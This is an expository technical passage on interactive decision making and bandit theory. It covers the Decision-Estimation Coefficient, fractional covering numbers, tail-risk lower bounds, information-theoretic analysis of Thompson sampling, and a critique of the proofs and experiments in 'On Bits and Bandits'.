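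Chen and colleagues write this out for data that the learner does not influence. A bandit learner could make $\tau$ large by concentrating on one coordinate, so the earlier proof of the $d\sqrt T$ rate averaged over coordinates.

### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

So far the prover has fixed the family before seeing the policy. We can instead work out how the policy behaves in a *reference environment* $\bar\nu$, then choose a single environment $\nu$ in which that behaviour has high loss. The prior puts all its weight on $\nu$, so there is nothing to guess, the mutual information is zero, and ordinary Fano gives no useful bound. But $\rho$ is still meaningful, as the probability that the policy's play in $\bar\nu$ would have had low loss in $\nu$.

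The convenient divergence here is squared Hellinger distance. It has an approximate version of the divergence decomposition,

$$\mathrm H^2(P_\nu,P_{\bar\nu})\le7\sum_a\mathbb E_{\bar\nu}[N_a]\,\mathrm H^2(\nu_a,\bar\nu_a),$$

where $\nu_a$ is the reward distribution of action $a$. Since the distance is symmetric, we can use pull counts from the reference environment, at the price of a factor of 7. If the right side is $B$, with $B\le1-\rho$, the theorem gives

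$$\Pr\nolimits_\nu(L\ge c)\ge\big(\sqrt{1-\rho}-\sqrt B\big)^2.$$

Suppose $B=0.04$ and the policy's play in $\bar\nu$, if evaluated in $\nu$, would lose at least $c$ half the time. Then when the policy runs in $\nu$, it loses at least $c$ at least 25% of the time.

How bad can such an environment be? *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the *Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, or DEC, to measure this. The version that gives the better lower bounds is the *constrained* DEC, which comes from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. Write $\ell_\nu(a)$ for the expected loss from one pull of $a$ in environment $\nu$. Then

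$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar\nu)=\inf_p\,\sup_\nu\Big\{\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\ell_\nu(a)]\;:\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[\mathrm H^2(\nu_a,\bar\nu_a)\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The learner picks a distribution $p$ over actions. An opponent then picks the environment where $p$ does worst, among those that look almost like a reference environment $\bar\nu$ on the actions $p$ plays. The DEC of a class is the largest value of this game over all $\bar\nu$, including mixtures of members of the class. The opponent may also pick $\bar\nu$ itself. Otherwise, the learner could rule out every alternative by spreading its pulls over all the arms, and incur no regret.

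For $K$ Gaussian arms, let $\bar\nu$ be the null environment. Under any $p$, some arm has probability at most $1/K$. If the opponent raises that arm's mean by $h$, the squared Hellinger distance on the arm is at most $h^2/4$. The constraint therefore allows $h=2\varepsilon\sqrt K$, and the DEC is at least $2\varepsilon\sqrt K(1-\tfrac1K)$. Foster and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, some environment makes the regret at least $T$ times the DEC with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues recover this bound from their theorem and remove the logarithms. When $K$ is large enough, this gives the correct rate $\sqrt{KT}$.

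The DEC averages losses, whereas the theorem is about the probability of a large loss. Chen and colleagues connect them through a *quantile DEC*, which replaces the average with the loss that $p$ reaches or exceeds with a given probability. For rewards, this replacement weakens the lower bound by only a constant factor and a term of order $\varepsilon$. The quantile version also applies to other losses, such as the error in estimating a parameter.

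To see why the DEC gives only $\sqrt{d/T}$ per round for linear bandits, instead of the true $d/\sqrt T$, we take pure noise as the reference. The squared coordinates of an action add up to at most 1, so under any $p$ some coordinate has an average square of at most $1/d$. The opponent can hide a vector of length $r=2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ along that coordinate. This is the same calculation as in the $K$-armed case, with $d$ coordinates in place of $K$ arms.

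Choosing a better reference environment would not help. The original DEC, the *offset* version, subtracts from the loss a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance, instead of limiting that distance. For linear bandits it is at most of order $d/\gamma$. Foster and colleagues show that the constrained DEC is at most the offset DEC plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, for any $\gamma$. With the best choice of $\gamma$, this bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

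The DEC measures how much a learner must lose to notice that $\bar\nu$ is not the true environment. It leaves out the loss from identifying which of many alternatives is true. The upper bound from Foster and colleagues includes that loss. Their algorithm has regret of about $T$ times the DEC, but with $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal E|/T}$ for a class $\mathcal E$ of environments. They left open how to bring the factor $\log|\mathcal E|$ into the lower bound.

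### The fractional covering number

To account for that missing work, we need a very small $\rho$ and a divergence that grows without bound as $\rho$ shrinks. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so it is nearly the same whether a blind guess succeeds with probability 1% or $10^{-15}$. The KL divergence $\mathrm{kl}(\tfrac12,\rho)$ grows like $\tfrac12\log(1/\rho)$.

Chen and colleagues define the *fractional covering number* at tolerance $\alpha$ as

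$$N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)=\inf_p\,\sup_\nu\,\frac1{p\big(a:\ell_\nu(a)\le\alpha\big)}.$$

An action drawn from the best distribution $p$ is within $\alpha$ of optimal with probability at least $1/N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)$ in every environment, and no distribution can guarantee a higher probability. Under mild conditions, $1/N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)$ is also the probability that the best guess made without data succeeds under the hardest prior. When the loss is the distance between the chosen action and the optimal one, $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)$ is essentially the ordinary covering number, which is the number of balls of radius $\alpha$ needed to cover all the optimal actions.

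The lower bound assumes that for some reference environment $\bar\nu$, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\|\bar\nu_a)$ is at most a constant $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for every action and every environment. Any policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\alpha T$ then needs

$$T\ge\frac{\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}(2\alpha)-2}{2C_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

To prove this, run the policy in $\bar\nu$ and pick the action from a random round. By the definition of $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, there is an environment $\nu$ in which this action loses $2\alpha$ or less with probability at most $1/N_{\mathrm{frac}}(2\alpha)$. If we run the policy in $\nu$ itself, the average loss is at most $\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the same event has probability at least $\tfrac12$. The divergence between the two transcript laws is at most $TC_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and data processing gives

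$$TC_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge\mathrm{kl}\Big(\tfrac12,\tfrac1{N_{\mathrm{frac}}(2\alpha)}\Big)\ge\tfrac12\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}(2\alpha)-\log2.$$

Rearranging gives the theorem, with $2\log 2\approx1.39$ in place of the 2.

For an upper bound, the learner draws about $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)\log(1/\delta)$ actions from the best $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of them is within $\alpha$ of optimal. The learner then runs a standard bandit algorithm such as UCB on only these actions. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most $\alpha T+\sqrt{T\,N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)}$, so about $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha/2)/\alpha^2$ rounds are enough for a regret of $\alpha T$.

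The lower bound is logarithmic in $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, while the upper bound is linear. Suppose there are $K$ arms whose means can be anything between 0 and 1. In the environment where arm $j$ has mean 1 and the rest have mean 0, only arm $j$ is within $\alpha<1$ of optimal. No distribution gives every arm a probability above $1/K$, so $N_{\mathrm{frac}}=K$. With 10,000 arms, Gaussian rewards and $\alpha=0.1$, we can take $C_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12$, and the lower bound is 8 rounds. The upper bound is of order $K/\alpha^2$, which is a million rounds here. The number of rounds needed is in fact of this order, because the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

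The lower bound is so small because its proof uses the largest possible amount of information, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$, for every round. The same overestimate removed the dependence on $K$ from the plain Fano argument.

With linear rewards, the upper bound is the loose one. In 100 dimensions, with $\theta$ of length 1, the earlier limit on a blind guess's chance of success implies that $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\tfrac14)$ exceeds $10^{15}$, but a learner needs only on the order of $d^2=10{,}000$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to reach the same accuracy. The lower bound is about 33 rounds.

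Chen and colleagues obtain a much better upper bound by combining the two measures. Let $T_{\mathrm{DEC}}(\alpha)$ be the smallest $1/\varepsilon^2$ for which the DEC is at most $\alpha$. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, and the DEC does not shrink too quickly as $\varepsilon$ falls, the number of rounds needed is at most of order

$$T_{\mathrm{DEC}}(\alpha)\,\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha/2),$$

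up to further logarithms. It is at least of the order of the larger factor, if $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a constant and we ignore the change in tolerance. The two bounds therefore differ by at most a square. The table gives the number of rounds for a small fixed $\alpha$, without constants and minor logarithms.

| | $K$ arms | Linear, $d$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| True order | $K/\alpha^2$ | $d^2/\alpha^2$ |
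| DEC, lower bound | $K/\alpha^2$ | $d/\alpha^2$ |
| $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, lower bound | $\log K$ | $d$ |
| $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, upper bound | $K/\alpha^2$ | exponential in $d$ |
| DEC and $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$, upper bound | $(K\log K)/\alpha^2$ | $d^2/\alpha^2$ |

Replacing $\log|\mathcal E|$ with $\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ can tighten the upper bound considerably. For concave reward functions in $d$ dimensions, the log covering number of the class is exponential in $d$, while $\log N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is about $d$. If the class is not convex, the upper bound must use the DEC of the class with all mixtures added. Chen and colleagues cite a partially observable problem where the DEC of the original class would give a false bound.

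### What "characterises learnability" means

A class of environments is *learnable* if for every $\alpha>0$ there is a finite $T$ and a policy whose regret is at most $\alpha T$ in every environment of the class. Chen and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise and means between 0 and 1, a class is learnable exactly when $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)$ is finite for every $\alpha>0$. For example, take infinitely many arms and a class with one environment for each arm, in which that arm has mean 1 and the rest have mean 0. Any distribution over the arms gives some of them arbitrarily little probability, so $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is infinite and the class is not learnable.

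This characterisation determines whether learning is possible in finite time, but the time may lie anywhere in an exponentially wide range. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, show that the fractional covering number $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ alone cannot narrow this range. They arrange the arms in a binary tree. Each branching point is an arm whose mean, $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$, indicates which branch leads to the best arm, and each leaf is a group of arms that might contain it. With 1,024 candidates in groups of one, the learner finds the best arm by following ten branching arms, pulling each often enough to tell which mean it has. With all 1,024 in a single group, there are no branching arms and the learner has to search the candidates. $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ is 1,024 in both cases, and groups of intermediate size give intermediate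 times.

Hanneke and Wang work with the reciprocal of $N_{\mathrm{frac}}$ and allow any noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Their proof of the lower bound uses no divergence. Suppose an algorithm finds an arm within $\alpha$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $T$ pulls. The proof runs this algorithm on fair coin flips instead of rewards. If the true rewards are 0 or 1, the flips match them all with probability $2^{-T}$, and the algorithm then behaves as it would in the true environment. So with coin flips, the algorithm finds such an arm with probability at least $(1-\delta)2^{-T}$ in every environment, without seeing any data. Hence $N_{\mathrm{frac}}(\alpha)\le2^T/(1-\delta)$.

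The argument depends on noise in the rewards. When rewards are exact, the digits of a single reward could encode the best arm, and no finite $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ exists. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that for some classes with exact rewards, learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory.

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) extends the result to an opponent who may choose a new mean-reward function from the class in every round. Regret is now measured against the best fixed arm in hindsight. The condition is the same, except that it applies to all averages of functions in the class.

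The difference between a stationary environment and an adversarial one can matter. Let the arms be the points between 0 and 1, and let the class contain every function that is 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. In a stationary environment, a random arm is optimal with probability $\tfrac12$, so learning is easy. But an opponent can alternate between two functions that are both 1 at one secret point and complementary almost everywhere else. Their average is 1 at that point and $\tfrac12$ almost everywhere else, so the learner would have to find a single point among infinitely many.

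*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) extends the fractional covering number to locally private learning, where the learner sees only a randomised version of each observation. Its lower bound does not need $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$. As before, a problem is learnable exactly when the covering number is finite, and the covering number alone cannot close the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

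### Rare but large losses

Two policies can have the same average regret even if one occasionally fails badly. The $(1-\delta)$-*quantile* of the loss is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the quantile that any policy can guarantee.

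Take two Gaussian arms with means $g/2$ and $-g/2$, and a second environment with the means swapped. The regrets of any transcript in the two environments add up to $gT$, and the divergence between the transcript laws is exactly $g^2T/2$ for every policy. The sharper form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then shows that no policy can guarantee a $(1-\delta)$-quantile below

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\log\frac1{4\delta(1-\delta)}}$$

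for $\delta<\tfrac12$. With 10,000 rounds, this is 71 at 90% confidence and 127 at 99%. The expected regret is at least $\delta$ times the quantile, but at 99% confidence that gives only 1.3, so the quantile bound is mainly useful for its own sake.

Their Fano version covers larger families, but it requires an upper bound on the mutual information that holds for every policy. In a longer version of the paper, Bongole and colleagues allow the reference law to depend on the policy and obtain a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log(1/\delta)}$ for $K$ arms.

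The interactive Fano theorem with the reverse divergence gives the same order. Under the null environment's law, the regret is below $T\Delta/2$ with probability at most $1/K$, and the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$ is again $T\Delta^2/(2K)$. If this average is below $\mathrm{kl}(1-\tfrac1K,\delta)$, the real regret is at least $T\Delta/2$ with probability at least $\delta$. With 64 arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the largest gap $\Delta$ that meets this condition is about 0.239. So in some environment there is at least a 1% chance that the regret is about 1,190 or more.

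*Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) replaces the event "loss below $c$" with any function $\varphi$ of the loss that takes values between 0 and 1. The random number used in the pull-count version of Fano's inequality turns $\varphi(L)$ into a yes-or-no event. Data processing then limits how far the mean of $\varphi(L)$ can be above or below its value under the reference law.

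They apply this to *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level $\beta$, it is the average loss in the worst $1-\beta$ fraction of runs. If losses lie between 0 and $L_{\max}$, their bound is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\ge\min_t\left\{t+\frac{L_{\max}}{1-\beta}\Big[b_t-\sqrt{I/2}\Big]_+\right\},$$

where $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0, and $b_t$ is the average of $[L-t]_+/L_{\max}$ when the transcript comes from the mixture and is independent of the environment. The mutual information $I$ remains in the formula, so each new problem needs its own bound on it, just as in the Fano version for quantiles. The DEC and the fractional covering number avoid this step by using $7T\varepsilon^2$ and $TC_{\mathrm{KL}}$ as limits that hold for every policy, though someone still has to calculate the DEC or the covering number for each class.

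Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund leave bandits to future work, but we can try their formula on the running example with 64 arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01. In this example $L_{\max}=100$, and the earlier limit on the information was 0.125 nats, so $\sqrt{I/2}$ is at most 0.25. With that limit, the formula gives a lower bound on CVaR of at most 75, even for the worst 1% of runs. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 80 on the average regret, which also holds for CVaR because CVaR is never below the average. The tail bound is weaker here because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, and because a learner without information already loses nearly the maximum in almost every run.

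## Does less regret always take more information?

In the $K$-armed family with a fixed gap, Fano's inequality rules out low regret for a learner whose transcript contains little information about the best arm. However, more information does not guarantee less regret, even in simple cases.

With 64 Gaussian arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, a learner that plays the arms in rotation throughout has a regret of about 98,400. A second learner rotates for 200,000 rounds and then sticks to the arm with the highest average. It picks the wrong arm with probability at most 0.25%, so its regret is below 20,000. The index of the best arm has 4.16 nats of entropy, and each learner's transcript contains at least 4.13 nats of information about it. The first learner has about five times the regret but slightly more information, because it never stops exploring.

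### An upper bound from the prior

Information also appears in upper bounds on regret. *Thompson sampling* plays each arm with the probability, given the record so far, that it is the best one. Let $A^*$ be the best arm and $H(A^*)$ its entropy under the prior. For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, prove that the Bayesian regret of this algorithm is at most

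$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

The proof compares the regret in each round with the information gained in it. Let $\alpha_a$ be the current probability that arm $a$ is best, and let $d_{ab}$ be the change in the expected reward of arm $a$ if we learned that arm $b$ is best. Thompson sampling plays arm $a$ with probability $\alpha_a$, so its expected regret in the round is $\sum_a\alpha_ad_{aa}$. By Pinsker's inequality, the reward adds at least $2\sum_{a,b}\alpha_a\alpha_bd_{ab}^2$ nats about $A^*$. Keeping only the terms with $a=b$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we get

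$$\Big(\sum_a\alpha_ad_{aa}\Big)^2\le K\sum_a\alpha_a^2d_{aa}^2\le\frac K2\times(\text{information gained}).$$

The ratio of squared regret to information gained is the *information ratio*, which *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes as roughly the regret incurred per bit. Here it is at most $K/2$ in every round. The total information gained over all rounds is at most $H(A^*)$, so applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives the theorem. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that this last step works for any algorithm with a bounded information ratio.

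With 64 arms, 10,000 rounds and a uniform prior, the bound is about 1,150. If one arm has a 97% chance of being best and the remaining 3% is split equally among the others, the bound falls to about 290. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, $d$ replaces the number of arms, $K$, in the bound.

Under a uniform prior, the entropy bound is larger than the true rate $\sqrt{KT}$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log K}$. Russo and Van Roy cite a 2013 result by Bubeck and Liu that removes this factor and bounds the regret of Thompson sampling by $14\sqrt{KT}$ for every prior. However, the entropy bound is smaller whenever $H(A^*)$ is below 392 nats, which is always the case with up to about $10^{170}$ arms.

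The information ratio implies that Thompson sampling can have high regret in a round only if the round is expected to reveal a lot of information. Unlike Fano's inequality, it does not imply that low regret requires learning. Russo and Van Roy noted in 2014 that they knew of no general lower bounds that depend on the prior.

### A price for regret in bits

*On Bits and Bandits* tries to supply such lower bounds. In its motivating example, one learner has already played many rounds, and a second starts later but can consult an outside source, such as a language model. The question is how many bits the second learner needs to catch up without suffering the same regret.

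The first result is a Fano bound for any prior. Choose $K$ decisions, each of which may be a random choice among arms, that are pairwise at least $\varepsilon$ apart in mean reward. Let $V$ be the index of the best of them, and let it be uniform. With information in bits, the claim is that

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\ge\frac{T\varepsilon}2\left(1-\frac{I(V;H)+1}{\log_2K}\right).$$

Now suppose that a learner can collect at most $R$ bits about the best arm over the whole game, where $0<R\le\log_2K$. The paper's lower bound on worst-case Bayesian regret is of order

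$$\sqrt{KT\,\frac{\log K}{R}},$$

and for $R=0$ the regret is linear in $T$. For Thompson sampling with observations that carry $R$ bits, the paper gives an upper bound of order $\log K\sqrt{KT/R}$. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$, and the paper leaves closing this gap to future work.

A related lower bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\,H(A^*)/\log K}$, has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's upper bound. It applies to learners whose choices move far enough away from the prior. Its constant must depend on the prior, because if the best arm's mean reward exceeds the others' by only $10^{-9}$, the regret is at most $T/10^9$, whatever the entropy.

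### Problems with the proofs

The Fano bound lacks a separation condition. It measures the distance between two decisions by their difference in mean reward, averaged over the prior, so a third decision can still be good in every environment. Suppose each of 64 arms gives reward 1 in its own environment and 0 in the others, so any two arms are $\tfrac2{64}$ apart on average. Add a safe arm that always gives 0.999. A learner that always plays the safe arm gets no information and has regret $0.001T$, but the formula gives a lower bound of $0.013T$. The bound holds for families in which low regret identifies the environment.

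To limit the information, the paper assumes that any two nearby decisions $p$ and $q$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le2\bar A\,\rho(p,q)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance and $\bar A$ is a constant. It then concludes that the transcript carries at most $2\bar A\varepsilon^2T$ bits about $V$. But $p$ and $q$ are probabilities of choosing arms, while the information in a transcript comes from the rewards. Given the past, the learner's next choice reveals nothing new about the environment. The paper takes the step from Yang and Barron, whose theorem concerns independent data and compares the distributions of the data themselves.

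The formula can fail with just two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but we do not know which is which. The two decisions are a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split between the arms, so $\varepsilon=0.2$. If every decision gives each arm a share between 40% and 60%, the assumption holds with $2\bar A\approx6.0$. By the formula, one pull can reveal at most 0.24 bits, but it actually reveals the full 1-bit answer.

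Appendix C of the paper applies this information bound to the $K$-armed bandit without first checking the assumption. No finite $\bar A$ works for all decisions, because the divergence is infinite if $q$ never plays an arm that $p$ plays occasionally. Allowing only decisions close to uniform makes $\bar A$ finite but large. If a small probability $\delta$ is moved from one half of the arms to the other, the KL divergence can be as small as $2\delta^2$ but no smaller. When the means lie between 0 and 1, some split of the arms always changes the mean reward by at most $\delta/\sqrt{K-1}$ on average. The assumption therefore requires $\bar A$ to be at least about $K$.

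The appendix's final bound is at most

$$\frac13\sqrt{\frac{T(K-1)}{6\bar A}},$$

which is then no more than about $0.14\sqrt T$. The dependence on $K$ has disappeared. The rate $\sqrt{KT}$ is correct, as the null-environment argument shows, but *On Bits and Bandits* does not prove it. So it does not undercut the claim by Gu and colleagues to have given the first proof of that rate from mutual information and Fano's inequality.

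The bounds for a learner limited to $R$ bits have a more basic problem. Suppose there are 1,024 arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0. The index of the best arm has 10 binary digits. The learner sees the first five and nothing else, not even its rewards, so $R=5$. Thompson sampling then picks at random among the 32 remaining arms. Over a million rounds its regret is about 969,000, but the upper bound, with the constant from the proof, is only about 101,000. The proof mistakenly treats $R$, the total for the whole game, as the amount the learner gains in every round.

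The lower bound is consistent with this example, but it grows at the wrong rate in $T$. If the prior is uniform and $R<\log_2K$, the probability of choosing correctly in any round is at most a constant less than 1. With a constant gap, the regret is therefore linear in $T$, as it is for $R=0$.

Outside information helps much more when the learner also sees its rewards. With the same five digits, such a learner faces an ordinary bandit with 32 arms, and its minimax regret falls from order $\sqrt{1024\,T}$ to order $\sqrt{32\,T}$, a factor of about 5.7. Each digit of the hint reduces the rate by a factor of $\sqrt2$, until only one arm is left.

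### Two experiments

*On Bits and Bandits* also reports a simulation with eight arms that give rewards of 0 or 1. The best arm has mean 0.55, the others have mean 0.45, and the prior is uniform. The simulation compares EXP3, Thompson sampling and a Bayesian algorithm called APS over 200 random runs. The algorithms that accumulated information faster had less regret.

However, the paper estimates information by how far an algorithm's probabilities for its next arm diverge from the prior. For Thompson sampling, those probabilities are the posterior, so the average divergence is the true mutual information. For other algorithms, the divergence measures how concentrated the choices are. A learner that always pulls arm 1 would score the maximum of 3 bits without using its rewards or learning anything about the other arms. An algorithm that settles on the best arm early has both low regret and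 concentrated choices, so part of the link between low regret and high information comes from how the paper measures information.

A second simulation ran Thompson sampling with three priors of different entropy. Regret was lower when the prior had lower entropy and there was less to learn, which agrees with Russo and Van Roy's bound. Regret rose with information in this simulation, whereas it fell with information in the first.

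The other experiment routes questions between a small and a large language model. Each run uses 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and each use of the large model subtracts 0.1. The router converts the small model's scores for the four answers into probabilities and computes their divergence from the uniform distribution. The stated rule sends a question to the large model if this divergence is above a threshold. That seems backwards, because a large divergence means the small model is confident.

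The table gives the mean regret over 10 sets of questions when the large model is Mixtral 8x7B, compared with a router that sends the same share of questions at random. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Small model | 50% to large model: random | 50%: bits | 70% to large model: random | 70%: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 | 36 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 44.5 | 38 | 35.6 | 32 |
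| Falcon 7B | 44.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 27.0 |

The bits-based router did better in all six cases, but its advantage nearly vanished when the models were similar in size. With Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B at 50%, the regrets were 40 and 40.4. Sending every question to Mixtral gave a regret of only 18.2 in the Mistral experiment, so with this penalty for using the large model, routing helps only if something else limits its use. The experiment supports using a small model's uncertainty to route questions, but it does not test the regret bounds, which don't predict these numbers.

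### Three phases of learning

Gu and colleagues ask how quickly a learner can gain information, and whether the policy that finds the best arm most often must also collect the most information. As before, one of $K$ arms has mean $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the others have mean $(1-\Delta)/2$. Checking whether an arm is good takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, so $m=T\Delta^2$ is roughly the number of arms the learner can check in $T$ pulls.

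After $T$ rounds, for $T\le K/\Delta^2$, the best possible chance of naming the right arm is of order

$$\frac{1+T\Delta^2}K.$$

The table gives this probability and the largest possible information about $J$, without constants. The last two columns are for a learner that must fix all its pulls in advance.

| Time available | Success | Information | Success, fixed pulls | Information, fixed pulls |
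|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m\le1$ | $1/K$ | $m/K$ | $1/K$ | $m/K$ |
| $1<m\le\log K$ | $m/K$ | $m^2/K$ | $m/(K\log(1+m))$ | $m/K$ |
| $\log K<m\le K$ | $m/K$ | $(m\log K)/K$ | $m/(K\log(1+m))$ | $m/K$ |

In the first phase, the learner does not have enough time to judge even one arm, so it can do no better than to pick an arm at random and keep pulling it. This arm is the best one with probability $1/K$, and in that case $T$ pulls provide about $T\Delta^2=m$ nats of evidence.

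In the second phase, the learner can reject arms that look bad and stay with one that looks good. Its chance of finding the best arm is about $m/K$. If it succeeds, it usually has time to pull that arm on the order of $T$ more times, which again provides about $m$ nats. The product is about $m^2/K$, so the information grows quadratically in $m$.

Once $m$ exceeds $\log K$, the information is the chance of success times $\log K$, as in the repaired Fano argument. More time then helps only by letting the learner check more arms, so the information again grows linearly in $T$, but $\log K$ times as fast as in the first phase.

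A simple policy reaches all these rates. For each arm, it keeps a score that rises by 1 for a reward of 1 and falls by 1 for a reward of 0. It drops the arm if the score falls to $-1/\Delta$ and otherwise keeps pulling it. For $\Delta=0.1$, a bad arm reaches this limit of $-10$ after 100 pulls on average, while the best arm has at most a 14% chance of ever reaching it.

A learner whose pulls are fixed in advance cannot drop bad arms early. It needs the extra factor of $\log K$ in its pulls because otherwise at least one bad arm will probably look better than the best arm by chance.

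### Finding the arm with less information

The policy above continues to pull a promising arm until time runs out. Gu and colleagues construct another that stops as soon as an arm looks good enough. It checks at most about $m$ arms and names the first whose score reaches

$$\frac{\log m}{\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}}.$$

With a million arms, $\Delta=0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, $m$ is 100 and this limit is about 23. A bad arm reaches 23 with probability at most 1%. So if the best arm is among the first ten the learner tries, there is at most a 9% chance that a bad arm stops the search too soon. The chance of success is still of order $m/K$, or about 1 in 10,000.

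A score of 23 multiplies the odds in favour of an arm by about 100. The score would have to reach about 69 before the arm was more likely than not to be the best of a million. The extra pulls needed to reach that score would help the learner find out whether its guess is right, but they would improve its chance of success by at most a constant factor. The stopping policy collects information of order at most $(m\log m)/K$, while the maximum is of order $(m\log K)/K$. In this example, the policy collects about a third of the maximum, ignoring constants, and that fraction shrinks as the number of arms grows if $m$ stays at 100.

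This limits the lower bounds we can prove with any formula based on mutual information, including Fano's inequality. Suppose a formula bounds every policy's success probability by a function of its information. To prove a bound for all policies, we would have to put in the maximum information, which is about 1,380 millionths of a nat here. But a stopping policy with $m=250$ collects about the same amount and succeeds about 250 times in a million, so the formula cannot give a bound below about 250 in a million, although the true order for $m=100$ is 100 in a million.

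For small chances of success $p$, a convenient form of Fano's inequality is

$$p\log\frac{Kp}e\le I(J;H).$$

With the maximum information for $m=100$, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of about 295 in a million. In general, the inequality is too weak by a factor of about $\log K/\log m$. This factor is constant only if $m$ is at least a fixed power of $K$, such as $\sqrt K$. The inequality also gives the right order when $m$ is bounded, and for learners with fixed pulls. It is loose when $m$ grows with $K$ but more slowly than any fixed power of $K$.

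Gu and colleagues get the correct limit in that range by using repetition. If some policy found the best arm too often in $T$ rounds, we could run it many times, shuffling the arms each time, and collect its guesses. The score test would then pick the best arm from these guesses with substantial probability. With about $K/(1+m)$ repetitions, up to a small constant, the procedure takes only a small fraction of $K/\Delta^2$ rounds. The earlier bounds show that no policy can succeed so often in that time, so the original policy cannot exist.

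They then use the limit on success to bound the information, reversing the usual order of a Fano argument. Each round adds at most order $\Delta^2$ nats times the probability of pulling the best arm. Summing these bounds gives order $(m+m^2)/K$, which matches the first two phases. For the third phase, they use the change of divergence described earlier.

### Choosing when to stop

The phases depend on the number of rounds being fixed. Suppose the learner may instead stop at a random time, as long as it uses at most $T$ rounds on average. It could run a full search of $K/\Delta^2$ rounds with probability $m/K$, and otherwise guess immediately. Its information is then of order $(m\log K)/K$ even when $m$ is far below 1, so the slow start disappears. The best chance of success is still of order $(1+m)/K$.

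Gu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no stopping rule can collect more information than this, up to constants. Their proof for fixed $T$ counts pulls in the null environment. A learner that waits for one arm to stand out may stop quickly in every real environment but never stop in the null one, so there may be no useful limit on those pulls.

### How loose the link is

The stopping policy separates information from the quality of a final guess, but not directly from regret, because a learner in a regret problem has to play every round. If it kept playing the arm it had named, it would collect the missing evidence anyway. The simulation in *On Bits and Bandits* could not have shown the separation either, because with eight arms $\log K$ is only about 2, which leaves hardly any middle phase.

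For the Gaussian $K$-armed family, we can bound how far information and regret can come apart. Only the best arm has a positive mean, so the learner's expected total reward is $\Delta$ times its expected pulls of that arm. The limit from Sarkar and colleagues on the information gained in each round gives a lower bound on this reward, and Fano's inequality gives an upper bound:

$$\frac{2I}\Delta\;\le\;\text{average total reward}\;\le\;T\Delta\,\frac{I+\log2}{\log K}.$$

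In the example with 64 arms and a million rounds, the largest possible reward is 100,000. A learner with 4.13 nats of information must have earned at least 83, and the upper bound does not limit its reward. The learner that rotates forever earns about 1,560, and the one that commits earns more than 80,000.

The upper bound does matter when information is scarce. A policy with 1 nat of information can earn at most about 40,700, so its regret is at least about 59,300. Each additional nat raises the limit on earnings by about 24,000, until it reaches the maximum. More information therefore lowers the minimum possible regret, but a policy may still earn less than its information allows.

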